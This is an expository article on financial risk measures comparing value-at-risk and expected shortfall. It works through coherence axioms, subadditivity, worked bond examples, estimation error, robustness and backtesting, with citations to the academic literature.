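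Whether a firm passes an ES test can also depend on the currency used. A firm that is $120 million short in the worst 0.5% of outcomes and has a $100 million surplus otherwise has a 99% ES of $10 million, so it fails. If a dollar is worth one unit of a foreign currency when the firm defaults and 1.5 units otherwise, then in that currency the shortfall is 120 million units, the surplus is 150 million, and the ES is −15 million, so the same firm passes. A VaR test has the same result in both currencies, because changing the currency doesn't turn a default into a surplus.

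A regulator could leave surpluses out by setting them to zero before calculating ES. The regulator would then have to tolerate some expected loss, since a limit of zero would forbid any chance of default. *Surplus-invariant risk measures* (2017) acknowledges that whether leaving surpluses out is an improvement depends on the purpose of the test. Koch-Medina and colleagues accept that a firm with a surplus may benefit its creditors or society, a benefit their model leaves out.

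The conflict affects other risk measures too. Regulators usually want a risk figure to fall by one dollar when a firm adds a dollar of cash, so that they can read the figure as an amount of capital. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), a literature review, explains that no figure can do this and also be unaffected by the size of surpluses. If a firm is certain to be solvent, for example, an extra dollar only adds to its surplus, but the figure would still have to fall. VaR avoids the problem only when it is used as a pass-or-fail test.

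### Traders whose own losses are capped

Basak and Shapiro's investor, who left the worst states uninsured under a VaR limit, disliked large losses. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) consider someone who cares much less about them, such as a trader who would lose a job and reputation but would not bear the bank's losses. They prove that neither a VaR limit nor an ES limit restrains such a trader, who can reach the same maximum expected utility with the limit as without it.

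The proof makes four assumptions. The first is that, to the trader, losing twice as much is less than twice as bad. The second is that the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a known price. The third is that the limit applies only to the distribution of the portfolio's value at a single future date. The fourth is that the price of protection, relative to the probability that it pays out, has no upper bound. This last assumption holds in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, as long as the share's expected return differs from the interest rate.

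The trader accepts a very small chance of a gigantic loss in exchange for a modest gain the rest of the time. Replacing a 1% chance of losing $1 billion with a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion leaves the 99% ES unchanged, but a trader who would be fired after either loss is now a thousand times less likely to be fired. The trade can also bring in more money up front, because buyers pay the most, relative to the probability, for protection against the worst states. By making the loss ever rarer and larger, the trader can fund any gain in the remaining states while staying within the limit.

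In a real market, buyers might doubt that a bank could pay out $1 trillion, and so offer less for its promise. That would make the extreme version of the strategy less profitable, but a trader can still gain from a much milder version.

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit that penalises large losses more than proportionally. If the penalty were the square of the loss, for example, a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion would count as a thousand times worse than a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. They show that, under fairly modest conditions, such limits do restrain a trader with limited liability.

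Another response is to apply the limit throughout the trading period, as banks do when they check their positions every day. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, found that this can work for both VaR and ES. At each moment, the risk manager calculates the risk over a short period, assuming the holdings stay the same. If the limit is strict enough relative to the returns on offer, it caps the size of the trader's position. But this result assumes the trader can hold only the underlying asset and cash. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader with access to derivatives can keep buying new short-lived options that meet an ES limit at every moment, so the limit again has no effect.

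ES limits can fail for more conventional investors too. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *A Dual Characterisation of Regulatory Arbitrage for Coherent Risk Measures*, study investors who want a high expected return and a low ES. In some markets these investors have no best portfolio, because they can always raise the expected return without raising ES. Leaving interest aside, this cannot happen at the 99% level if market prices fit a pricing rule under which protection against any outcome costs less than 100 times that outcome's probability. It does happen if no such rule exists. Armstrong and Brigo assume that protection can cost any multiple of the outcome's probability, however large, so no confidence level would make the limit effective in their model.

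With normally distributed returns, the condition depends on the best available Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return minus the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation. Herdegen and Khan calculate that if this ratio is 2.5, an ES limit works only when the tail is smaller than about 1.6% of outcomes. A 99% limit would therefore restrain investors, but a 97.5% limit would not, because the best portfolio's expected gain is so large that its ES is negative, and doubling the position makes it more negative. A ratio of 2.5 would be remarkable over a year and almost unheard of over the day or two weeks that trading limits usually cover, so ordinary investors face this danger mainly when they overestimate the expected return.

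## Coherence: four axioms and the case for subadditivity

Much of the support for ES comes from its subadditivity, a property that VaR lacks. The ES of two positions held together is never more than the sum of their separate ES figures. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made subadditivity one of four axioms for risk measures and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four.

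### The four axioms

Artzner and colleagues began with a regulator who decides which positions are acceptable. They defined the risk of an unacceptable position as the smallest amount of extra capital that would make it acceptable, if the firm put the money in a prudent investment. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, write the axioms in terms of losses. If ρ(X) is the risk of a loss X, they are:

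| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X − c) = ρ(X) − c for any amount of cash c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hX) = h × ρ(X) for any h ≥ 0 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) |

Monotonicity means that a position which never loses more than another should not need more capital. Some familiar measures violate this. For example, a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 cannot lose money. Its average loss is −$1 and the standard deviation is about $9.95, so a measure defined as the average loss plus two standard deviations gives the ticket a risk of $18.90, compared with zero for having no ticket.

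Translation invariance means that adding a dollar of cash lowers the risk figure by a dollar. The standard deviation does not satisfy this axiom because adding cash leaves its value unchanged.

Under positive homogeneity, doubling a position doubles the capital it needs. Two units of the same bond do not offset each other, so there is no reason to require less than double. The axiom also makes the capital requirement the same whether the firm counts in dollars or cents.

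VaR satisfies these three axioms for every loss distribution. Only subadditivity separates it from ES.

### Why combining positions should not add risk

The main argument for subadditivity is that a merger does not create risk. Suppose that two firms have losses X and Y and capital of k and m. If they merge and pool their capital, the amount by which the merged firm falls short is

(X + Y − k − m)⁺ ≤ (X − k)⁺ + (Y − m)⁺.

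The right-hand side is the total shortfall of the two separate firms. The inequality holds in every outcome, because after the merger one firm's spare capital can cover the other's losses. If the separate amounts of capital were adequate, their sum should be adequate for the merged firm.

This argument is about the size of the shortfall. The merged firm can still be more likely to fail than either firm was alone, because a large loss in either half can make the whole firm fail. VaR is the capital that keeps the probability of failure below a chosen level, so it can rise after a merger even though the merger never increases the total shortfall.

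Regulators also have a practical reason to want subadditivity. If a firm needed more capital as a whole than its parts would need separately, it could reduce its requirement by splitting into subsidiaries, without reducing its total losses.

Subadditivity also helps a bank delegate. A head of trading who wants to keep total risk below $100 million can give one desk a limit of $60 million and another a limit of $40 million, without knowing how their positions interact. If the bank uses VaR, both desks can stay within their limits while the bank exceeds $100 million. Emmer and colleagues say this makes it difficult to decentralise risk management using VaR.

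### Two bonds

Two independent bonds each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. The probability is 92.16% (0.96²) that neither defaults, 7.68% that exactly one does, and 0.16% that both do.

A single bond has a more than 95% chance of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is 0. The pair has a 92.16% chance of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is 100.

For one bond, default accounts for 4 percentage points of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the 95% ES is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% chance of losing 200 and another 4.84% in which the loss is 100:

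(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

An investor with enough money for two bonds could also buy two units of the same one:

| Holding | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 200 | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 4% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Two different bonds | 7.84% | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two units of one bond | 4% | 4% | 0 | 160 |

An investor who wants the lowest VaR would choose two units of the same bond, even though this has 25 times the chance of a total loss as splitting the money between two independent bonds. Similarly, spreading 10,000 across 100 independent bonds of this kind gives a 95% VaR of 700, while putting all of it into one bond gives a VaR of 0.

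Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, call a textbook example of this type pathological and point out that the violation disappears at confidence levels above 98%. The two-bond example is similar. VaR violates subadditivity only at levels between 92.16% and 96%, and at 99% it is 100 for each bond and 100 for the pair. But if the bonds are safer, with a default probability of 0.8%, the 99% VaR is again 0 for each bond and 100 for the pair. The violation can occur at any level a regulator chooses, because there are bonds whose default probability is slightly smaller than the tail probability.

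### Why ES is always subadditive

Acerbi and Tasche write ES using weights, which makes it easy to see why ES is always subadditive. Each outcome receives a weight w between 0 and 1 according to how much of it belongs to the tail, and the average weight must be 1−p. ES is the largest value of E[wX]/(1−p) over all such weights.

For the pair of bonds at the 95% level, the outcome in which both default has a weight of 1. The outcomes with one default have a weight of about 0.63, because only 4.84 percentage points of their combined 7.68% probability fit into the tail. With these weights, each bond contributes 51.6 to the pair's ES of 103.2.

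These weights are the worst for the pair, but not for either bond alone. The first bond does most harm when every outcome in which it defaults has a weight of 1, and those weights give its own ES of 80. The same reasoning applies to any two losses. If w gives the largest value for X + Y, then

ES_p(X + Y) = E[wX]/(1−p) + E[wY]/(1−p) ≤ ES_p(X) + ES_p(Y).

A bank can use the 51.6 to decide how much capital to assign to each bond. Emmer and colleagues describe this method, in which a position's share is its average loss in the portfolio's tail. They also describe a diversification index, the portfolio's risk divided by the sum of the positions' separate risks. For ES it is 103.2/160, or about 65%. An index close to 100% would mean that the positions hardly diversify each other.

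### The worst average over a set of forecasts

Artzner and colleagues also showed that methods based on scenarios can produce every coherent measure. Their result is now known as the representation theorem. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a set of probability distributions such that

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[X] over all distributions Q in the set.

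Here E_Q[X] is the average loss under the probabilities in Q. A regulator who uses a coherent measure in effect asks several forecasters for the average loss and takes the highest answer. Kou and Peng trace the theorem to a 1981 result by the statistician Peter Huber, who used the same axioms.

A measure of this form is subadditive. Under any one distribution, the average of X + Y is the average of X plus the average of Y. The distribution that is worst for the sum may not be the worst for X or for Y, so the largest average of the sum cannot exceed the largest average of X plus the largest average of Y.

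The converse is harder, and the usual proof is geometric. Under the four axioms, adding two acceptable positions or scaling one up gives another acceptable position. The acceptable positions therefore form a cone, and a flat plane can separate the cone from any position outside it. The plane has one coefficient for each outcome, and monotonicity ensures that none is negative, so dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. Under those probabilities, every acceptable position has an average loss of zero or less, while the position outside the cone has a positive average loss. The set consists of the distributions found this way for all unacceptable positions.

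For ES, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/(1−p) times its original probability, or 20 times at the 95% level. The next table applies this limit to the two bonds.

| Outcome | Actual probability | Highest allowed | Worst case for the first bond | Worst case for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defaults | 92.16% | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Only the first defaults | 3.84% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
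| Only the second defaults | 3.84% | 76.8% | 0 | 48.4% |
| Both default | 0.16% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

In the first bond's column, the probability of default is 80%, so the average loss is 80. In the pair's column, the average loss is 0.968 × 100 + 0.032 × 200 = 103.2. Both figures match the earlier calculation.

Raising the confidence level p allows more distributions. At p = 0, only the actual distribution is allowed, so ES is the average loss. As p approaches 1, the limit on each probability disappears and ES approaches the largest possible loss.

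The theorem also implies that a measure can be coherent without being a sensible way to set capital. The average loss is coherent, since its set contains a single distribution, and so is the worst loss in any fixed list of scenarios, even if the list is badly chosen.

### Positions too large to sell quickly

A fund may own so much of one bond that selling it would push down the price. A fund with twice as much could then lose more than twice as much, and should arguably hold more than twice the capital. This conflicts with positive homogeneity and also with subadditivity, which on its own implies that ρ(2X) is at most 2ρ(X).

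In 2002, Föllmer and Schied, and separately Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, proposed a broader class called convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with convexity:

ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y), for any λ between 0 and 1.

If an investor moves half of a portfolio from X to Y, for example, the risk of the mixture is at most the average of the two risks. Diversification still helps, but capital can grow faster than the size of a position. In the representation theorem, each distribution now has a penalty, and the risk is the largest value of the average loss minus the penalty. The set can therefore include implausible distributions without letting them determine the risk.

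The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γX)], is convex but not coherent. A larger γ means more aversion to large losses. With γ = 0.01, the measure is about 6.6 for one of the bonds, 13.3 for two different bonds and 22.8 for two units of the same bond. Doubling the holding of one bond therefore more than triples the capital required.

The drawback is that the firm can now reduce its total requirement from 22.8 to 13.3 by moving one of the two units into a subsidiary. If the regulator set the higher figure because two units are hard to sell, this is a loophole, because both companies would still have to sell the same bond to the same buyers.

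A defender of coherence can reply that the cost of selling belongs in the loss variable. Suppose a forced sale of one large block of bonds costs $1 million and a forced sale of two costs $4 million. If X is the loss on one block, the loss on two is 4X rather than 2X, and positive homogeneity correctly gives it four times the capital. This reply keeps the axioms intact but weakens the case for adding up desk limits. Two desks with one block each would each report a risk of $1 million, but a bank that had to sell both blocks at once would lose $4 million, so it would have to assess the combined position.

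### Mergers and break-ups

In 2008, Dhaene and colleagues argued that a subadditive capital rule can leave creditors worse off after a merger. The pooled-capital inequality assumes that the merged firm keeps all of the two firms' capital, but a subadditive rule may let it hold less.

Changing the default probability in the bond example from 4% to 5% shows how this can happen. Each bond now has a 95% ES of 100, so if two firms each own one bond and hold capital equal to its ES, both can cover any loss. If they merge, the ES of the two bonds together is 105, so the merged firm can return 95 to its owners. Its creditors, who faced no risk before the merger, then face a 0.25% chance of a shortfall of 95.

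With the original 4% bonds, the merger helps creditors. Two separate firms with capital of 80 each have an expected shortfall to creditors of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total. A merged firm with capital of 103.2 has an expected shortfall of about 0.15. A capital discount for diversification can therefore be too generous in some cases. That is a reason to limit the discount, but not to require the merged firm to hold more capital than the two firms held separately, as VaR can.

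A more basic objection is that a merger can spread failure from one business to another. Suppose that two firms have capital of 100 each, and one of them loses 250. If they are separate, the losing firm's creditors lose 150 and the other firm survives. If they have merged, creditors lose only 50, but both businesses fail. The merger reduces the shortfall, as the inequality guarantees, but still does more damage if a firm's failure harms people other than its creditors.

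Kou and Peng cite Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as one that may have created extra risk. In response to the argument about splitting, they say that a rule that encourages a bank to split up might be good, because the loss of one unit would no longer bankrupt the rest. They add that a subadditive rule gives banks a reason to merge until they are too big to fail. They conclude only that such incentives cannot settle whether a risk measure should be subadditive.

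That conclusion seems right for separate companies. It has much less force inside a single bank, where the trading desks already share capital and one desk's losses can bring down the others. A regulator worried about very large banks can also add a separate charge for size, instead of relying on a measure that penalises diversification only for certain loss distributions.

Kou and Peng also question whether the sum of the separate risks is a useful upper limit on the combined risk, when the combined risk can be calculated directly. In their example, a trader sells an option to buy a share at $95 and owns an option to buy the same share at $100. The two together can cost the trader at most $5, because the second option covers any rise in the price above $100. Taken separately, the sold option might require a deposit of about $20 and the owned option none, so the sum is about four times the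 largest possible loss.

They add that a bank knows only estimates, and if it underestimates the ES of each desk, the sum can be lower than the bank's true ES. This is true, but any measure would have this problem. With VaR, the sum can be too low even when every estimate is perfect. A limit based on the sum is less precise than a direct calculation of the combined risk, so it is most useful when nobody can do that calculation in time.

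### How often VaR breaks the rule

VaR is subadditive for many common models of market prices. Emmer and colleagues list several results. One covers elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and Student's t. In this family, the VaR of any portfolio is its average loss plus a fixed multiple of its spread, and the spread of a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the separate spreads. VaR is therefore subadditive at any level above 50%.

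Another result concerns independent losses with the same fat-tailed distribution. Far out in the tail, two such losses add up to a huge amount almost only when one of them is huge by itself. For Pareto losses, the chance that the sum exceeds x is then about twice the chance for one loss, or 2x^(−a). Setting this equal to 1−p gives

VaR_p(X + Y) ≈ 2^(1/a) × VaR_p(X).

Subadditivity requires the multiple to be at most 2, which is the case when the tail index a is at least 1.

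| Tail index a | VaR of the pair as a share of the two separate VaRs, far in the tail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 1.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 200% |

Losses with an index of 1 or less have no finite average, so for independent losses the rule fails in the far tail only when the average is infinite. Danielsson and colleagues (2013) extended this finding to fat-tailed returns that may depend on each other. Kou and Peng cite their work as evidence that VaR is subadditive in most situations that matter.

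The confidence level at which VaR becomes subadditive depends on the tail index. For two independent Pareto losses with an index of 1.1, the pair's 99% VaR is about 3% below the sum of the separate VaRs. At the 95% level it is about 4% above the sum, even though the average loss is finite.

The results also rely on smooth tails. A loan that either defaults or doesn't has no such tail, and neither does an option that pays out only after a crash, if the confidence level is just too low to include the crash. The failure of subadditivity is therefore mostly a theoretical concern for a portfolio of shares but a practical one for loans and insurance-like contracts, especially if traders choose their positions to keep VaR low.

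To measure losses beyond VaR, Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall, the median loss in the tail instead of the average. They show that it is VaR at a higher level, so the median of the worst 5% is the 97.5% VaR. Median shortfall is subadditive for the bonds with a 4% default probability but not for bonds with a 2% default probability. Kou and Peng prefer it partly because it is less sensitive to errors in the model of the tail, a quality that is hard to combine with subadditivity.

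### Axioms that lead to ES

Many risk measures are coherent, so coherence alone does not single out ES. ES is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution and is never below VaR at the same level. This makes it the smallest correction to VaR among such measures, but does not justify starting from VaR.

Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, reached ES without mentioning VaR and without assuming subadditivity. They kept monotonicity and added three other axioms:

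- Law invariance: two losses with the same distribution have the same risk.
- Prudence: if a series of approximations comes ever closer to the true loss, the risk figures for the approximations do not settle below the true figure.
- No reward for concentration: there is some event, such as a financial crisis, for which any two positions that both have their largest losses in that event receive no discount when a firm holds them together. Their combined risk is exactly the sum of the separate risks.

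Wang and Zitikis prove that the only measures with these properties are ES and fixed multiples of it. If the event has a probability of 5%, the measure is ES at the 95% level. Their theorem covers losses with a finite average. They also show that no useful measure satisfies the axioms once losses with infinite averages are included.

VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Suppose two positions each lose 100 in a crisis, which has a 5% probability. At other times, the first loses an amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely, and the second loses 100 minus that amount. Each position has a 95% VaR of 100. Together they lose exactly 100 in normal times and 200 in the crisis, so their combined VaR is also 100. A bank using VaR would give the pair a 50% discount for diversification, although the positions offset each other only when there is no crisis. The ES is 100 for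 each position and 200 for the pair, so it gives no discount. VaR can therefore reward diversification that fails in a crisis, as well as penalise real diversification as it did in the bond example.

Most other coherent measures also break the concentration axiom. One example is the average of the 95% ES and the 99% ES. If two positions share their worst 5% of outcomes but not their worst 1%, this average is lower for the pair than the sum of its values for the two positions.

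Wang and Zitikis found an example of shared tails in the daily returns of the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones in 2009. The six worst days out of 252 were the same for all three indices, so a portfolio of the three would have received no diversification discount under ES at about the 97.6% level. In other years the pattern appeared only sometimes and approximately. They say the choice between VaR and ES depends on whether a regulator wants the concentration axiom, and do not claim that ES is always better.

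The axiom is demanding because it fixes the exact risk of every concentrated pair. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) call it "arguably quite strong" in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* and replace it with an aversion to concentration, which prescribes no formula for the combined risk. Any measure with this property must be a function of ES and the average loss. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition similar to prudence leaves only ES.

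Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) give the most recent derivation of ES in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. They imagine that two institutions must each take one of two losses, and that a fair coin decides who takes which. Before the toss, the institutions can agree that one will pay the other an amount that depends on the result. The new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, requires that the best such payment bring each institution's risk to exactly the average of the two original risks. The coin then adds no risk that the payment can't remove, and it doesn't make existing risk disappear.

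Suppose that one position has an 8% chance of losing 100 and the other never loses anything. At the 95% level, VaR and ES are both 100 for the risky position and 0 for the safe one, so each measure averages 50 across the two positions. If a coin toss decides which bank gets which position, each bank has a 4% chance of losing 100 before the toss. Each bank's VaR is then 0, so the toss removes all the risk measured by VaR without changing the total loss in any outcome. Each bank's ES is 80, which is higher than 50 because neither bank knows which position it will get. If they agree that whoever gets the safe position will pay the other 50, neither bank can lose more than 50, and the ES of each is 50.

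Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that VaR fails this axiom at every confidence level. ES satisfies it, but so do other measures, including the entropic one. To single out ES, they also assume monotonicity, prudence and positive homogeneity, that a loss that is certain has a risk equal to its amount, and that spreading a loss out around the same average never reduces its risk. Subadditivity then follows from the assumptions. Someone who rejects positive homogeneity because large positions are hard to sell can accept the other assumptions and still choose a different measure.

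## Estimating and checking a tail forecast

The axioms apply to a known loss distribution. A bank has to estimate that distribution from past losses, and few of those losses fall in the tail. In a year of 250 trading days, it should expect 2.5 losses beyond its 99% VaR and about six beyond its 97.5% VaR. It needs some of these losses to estimate the risk measure and others to check the estimate.

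### Sampling error

Suppose a bank estimates its 99% VaR by historical simulation from 250 independent days, using the third-largest loss as the estimate. For any continuous distribution, the true chance of a larger loss lies between about 0.3% and 2.5% in nine cases out of ten. A figure labelled "99% VaR" could therefore easily be the 97.5% VaR or the 99.7% VaR. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, found that the standard methods banks and regulators use produce "extremely uncertain" forecasts in small samples.

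ES is harder to estimate than VaR because it also depends on the size of the losses beyond VaR. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy, by an amount that depends on the tail. With normally distributed losses, the 99% ES needs only about 15% more data than the 99% VaR.

For fat tails, Daouia and Stupfler (2025), in *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, give a formula for the error of the simplest estimate of ES, which is the average of the worst losses in the sample. If the sample should contain k losses beyond VaR, the standard error, as a share of the true ES, is roughly

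√[ 2(a−1) / (a² × (a−2) × k) ].

The corresponding figure for VaR is 1/(a√k). Squaring both figures and dividing shows that estimating ES takes 2(a−1)/(a−2) times as much data as estimating VaR to the same relative accuracy. This ratio is 4 when the tail index a is 3, and 22 when it is 2.1. At an index of 2 or below, the losses have infinite variance and the formula no longer applies, although ES is finite for any index above 1.

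The next table shows standard errors after ten years of independent daily data, when k is 25.

| Tail | 99% VaR | 99% ES, average of worst losses | 99% ES, fitted Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3% | 3% | – |
| Pareto-like, a = 4 | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Pareto-like, a = 3 | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Pareto-like, a = 2.1 | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| Pareto-like, a = 1.5 | 13% | infinite | 42% |

The last column uses a different estimate of ES. The analyst estimates the tail index a from the worst losses and multiplies the estimated VaR by a/(a−1), the ratio of ES to VaR in a Pareto tail. Daouia and Stupfler are the first to state this estimate's error, which is finite whenever a is above 1. The estimate is biased when the tail isn't close to a Pareto tail, and the table leaves out this bias.

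Infinite variance, which a tail index below 2 implies, is a realistic possibility. Daouia and Stupfler estimate a tail index of about 1.8 both for weekly losses on the shares of the insurer AIG from 2000 to 2010 and for large tornado losses in the United States, and 1.4 for storm losses in China. Their estimate for an index built from three US stock market indices is about 2.6.

These comparisons use the same confidence level for both measures. A regulator can partly make up for the extra error in ES by lowering the ES confidence level from 99% to 97.5%, which puts 2.5 times as many losses in the tail. In a Pareto tail, the 97.5% ES has a smaller relative error than the 99% VaR if the tail index is above 6, and a larger one if it is below 6. With an index of 3, the relative error in ES is about 27% larger. Liu, Liu and colleagues also find, in *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk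 and Expected Shortfall*, that the 99% VaR is less uncertain than the 97.5% ES when tails are heavy.

Emmer and colleagues reply that banks often estimate ES from more points than VaR. In a simulation with 100,000 draws, the 99% ES is the average of the 1,000 largest losses, while the 99% VaR depends on the few losses near the 1,000th largest. Using more points helps with the random variation between runs of the same simulation, but not with errors in the distribution behind the draws, which the bank had to choose using a limited number of real losses.

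### One extra loss

A bank that calculates its 99% ES from 250 days of data averages the 2.5 largest daily losses. If it then adds one day with a loss of $100 million, far larger than any other in the record, ES rises by almost $40 million. VaR usually moves only to a neighbouring loss in the sorted list, and it would move by the same amount if the new loss were $100 billion.

Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo studied this sensitivity in a 2010 article. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the data, such as one added loss, can change it only a little. They showed that robustness conflicts with subadditivity for measures that take a weighted average of the losses sorted by size, a broad class that includes both VaR and ES.

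A risk measure that is a weighted average of losses cannot be both subadditive and robust. It is subadditive only if a larger loss never gets a smaller weight than a smaller loss. It is robust only if the very largest losses get zero weight, since otherwise one huge loss could move the average arbitrarily far. Together, these conditions would make every weight zero, but the weights must add up to one. VaR is robust because it puts all its weight on one loss and none on the larger ones, which is also why it is not subadditive.

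How sensitive ES is to a new loss also depends on how it is estimated. According to Emmer and colleagues, the 2010 article found the historical 99% ES much more sensitive than an ES calculated from a fitted normal or Laplace distribution, the latter having somewhat fatter tails. A bank can therefore make its ES steadier by fitting a thin-tailed distribution, but that distribution may be wrong about the losses that ES is meant to measure.

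Emmer and colleagues object to discounting extreme losses as outliers. In many sciences, a reading far from all the others is probably a measurement error, but very large losses do happen in finance and insurance, and an insurer probably records its largest claims more carefully than its small ones. A risk measure that hardly responds to these losses therefore makes little use of good data.

Some researchers prefer to ask whether small recording errors can cause large changes in the measure. They use the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average change in the outcomes that turns one into the other. Expected shortfall (ES) passes this test because, at the 99% level, it can change by at most 100 times that distance. If a bank's loss figures are wrong by an average of $1,000 a day, its ES is wrong by at most $100,000.

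VaR can also be unstable. Suppose a bank has held position B, which can lose $2 billion, for 1,000 days and lost that amount on five of them. Its historical 99.5% VaR is $1 million, but one more day with a $2 billion loss would raise it to $2 billion. VaR is robust only where the distribution has no gap at the chosen level, and portfolios of loans or options often have gaps.

The objection to robustness is persuasive when the loss was real and could happen again. It is weaker when a bank has only 250 days of data, because whether a once-in-ten-years loss appears among them is mostly luck, and the bank's capital requirement would depend on that luck. Daouia and Stupfler describe the debate over whether robustness is relevant as still very much open.

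### Counting exceedances

A backtest compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. For VaR, the analyst marks each day on which the loss was larger than that day's forecast, called an exceedance or a violation. If the 99% VaR forecasts are right and losses are continuous, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever the distribution of losses and however much it changes from day to day.

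If a 99% value-at-risk model is correct and exceedances are independent from day to day, the number of exceedances in 250 days follows a binomial distribution, with an 89% chance of four or fewer and a 4% chance of six or more. An analyst who rejects the model after six or more exceedances will therefore wrongly reject a correct model about one year in 25.

The same rule misses many bad models. Suppose the bank's VaR is too low, so that the true chance of an exceedance is 2% a day instead of 1%. The chance of catching the error, by seeing six or more exceedances in a year, is only 38%. With four years of data and a cutoff of 16 exceedances, it rises to about 85%, but by then the bank has used the model for four years.

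The timing of exceedances also matters. Emmer and colleagues cite the economist Peter Christoffersen's result that VaR forecasts are valid only if exceedances have the right probability and are independent of each other. A bank that reports the same VaR every day can have the right number of exceedances over ten years, but nearly all of them will fall in turbulent periods, when its VaR is too low. Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier developed a test for this clustering that uses the number of days between exceedances.

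A forecaster can pass both tests and still be useless. Each morning, a computer could draw a random number and report a VaR of $1 trillion with probability 99% and minus $1 trillion with probability 1%. The loss exceeds VaR on exactly the days when the computer reports minus $1 trillion, so exceedances have a probability of 1% and are independent. To detect this, the analyst has to look at the forecasts themselves, not only at whether losses exceeded them.

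### A score for VaR

One way to do this is to give the forecaster a penalty each day that depends on the forecast x and the actual loss y, and then average the penalties. The penalty formula is called a scoring rule. The standard rule for VaR is

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − p) × (x − y),

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the forecast was at least as large as the loss and 0 otherwise. At the 99% level, a forecast $1 million above the loss costs $10,000 and a forecast $1 million below it costs $990,000. The computer that usually reports $1 trillion would receive a penalty of about $10 billion on a typical day.

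To see why the best forecast is VaR, suppose that a forecaster raises x by one dollar. With probability P(L ≤ x), the loss is below the forecast and the penalty rises by 1−p. Otherwise it falls by p. The expected change is

(1−p) × P(L ≤ x) − p × (1 − P(L ≤ x)) = P(L ≤ x) − p.

Under the quantile score, raising the forecast x lowers the expected penalty as long as P(L ≤ x) is below p, so the forecaster should keep raising x until the probability reaches p. That value of x is the VaR at level p. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule makes the expected penalty smallest only at the quantity's true value. The average loss is elicitable through the squared error, and the median through the absolute error.

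A scoring rule that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can produce absurd rankings. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value whose long-run average is 1. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast each day's true average, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Average penalty | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
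|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Error as a share of the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician scores best only under squared error, the one rule in the table whose best forecast is the average. Absolute error favours the pessimist because its best forecast is the median, which is less than half the average here. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance either which rule will apply or which quantity to report, and in the second case using a rule whose best forecast is that quantity.

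### Why ES has no score of its own

Gneiting proved that no scoring rule matches ES. The proof relies on a condition that Kent Osband found in 1985. If an elicitable quantity has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for any mixture of them. To see why, suppose that t is the best forecast under some rule for each of two distributions, and that a coin toss decides which distribution applies. The expected penalty of any forecast is then the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions. Since t minimises both, it also minimises their average.

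ES violates this condition. At the 50% level, ES is the average loss over the worse half of outcomes. A counterexample at this level consists of a certain loss of 1, a loss that is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and an equal mixture of the two.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | 50% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky loss | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
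| Equal mixture | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.25 |

For the risky loss, the worse half consists of the 1/4 chance of losing 2 and another 1/4 in which the loss is 0, so the average is 1. For the mixture, it consists of the 1/8 chance of losing 2 and 3/8 of the chance of losing 1:

(1/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.25.

No rule can make ES the best forecast for every loss, because such a rule would have to make 1 the best forecast for both original losses, and therefore for their mixture, whose ES is 1.25.

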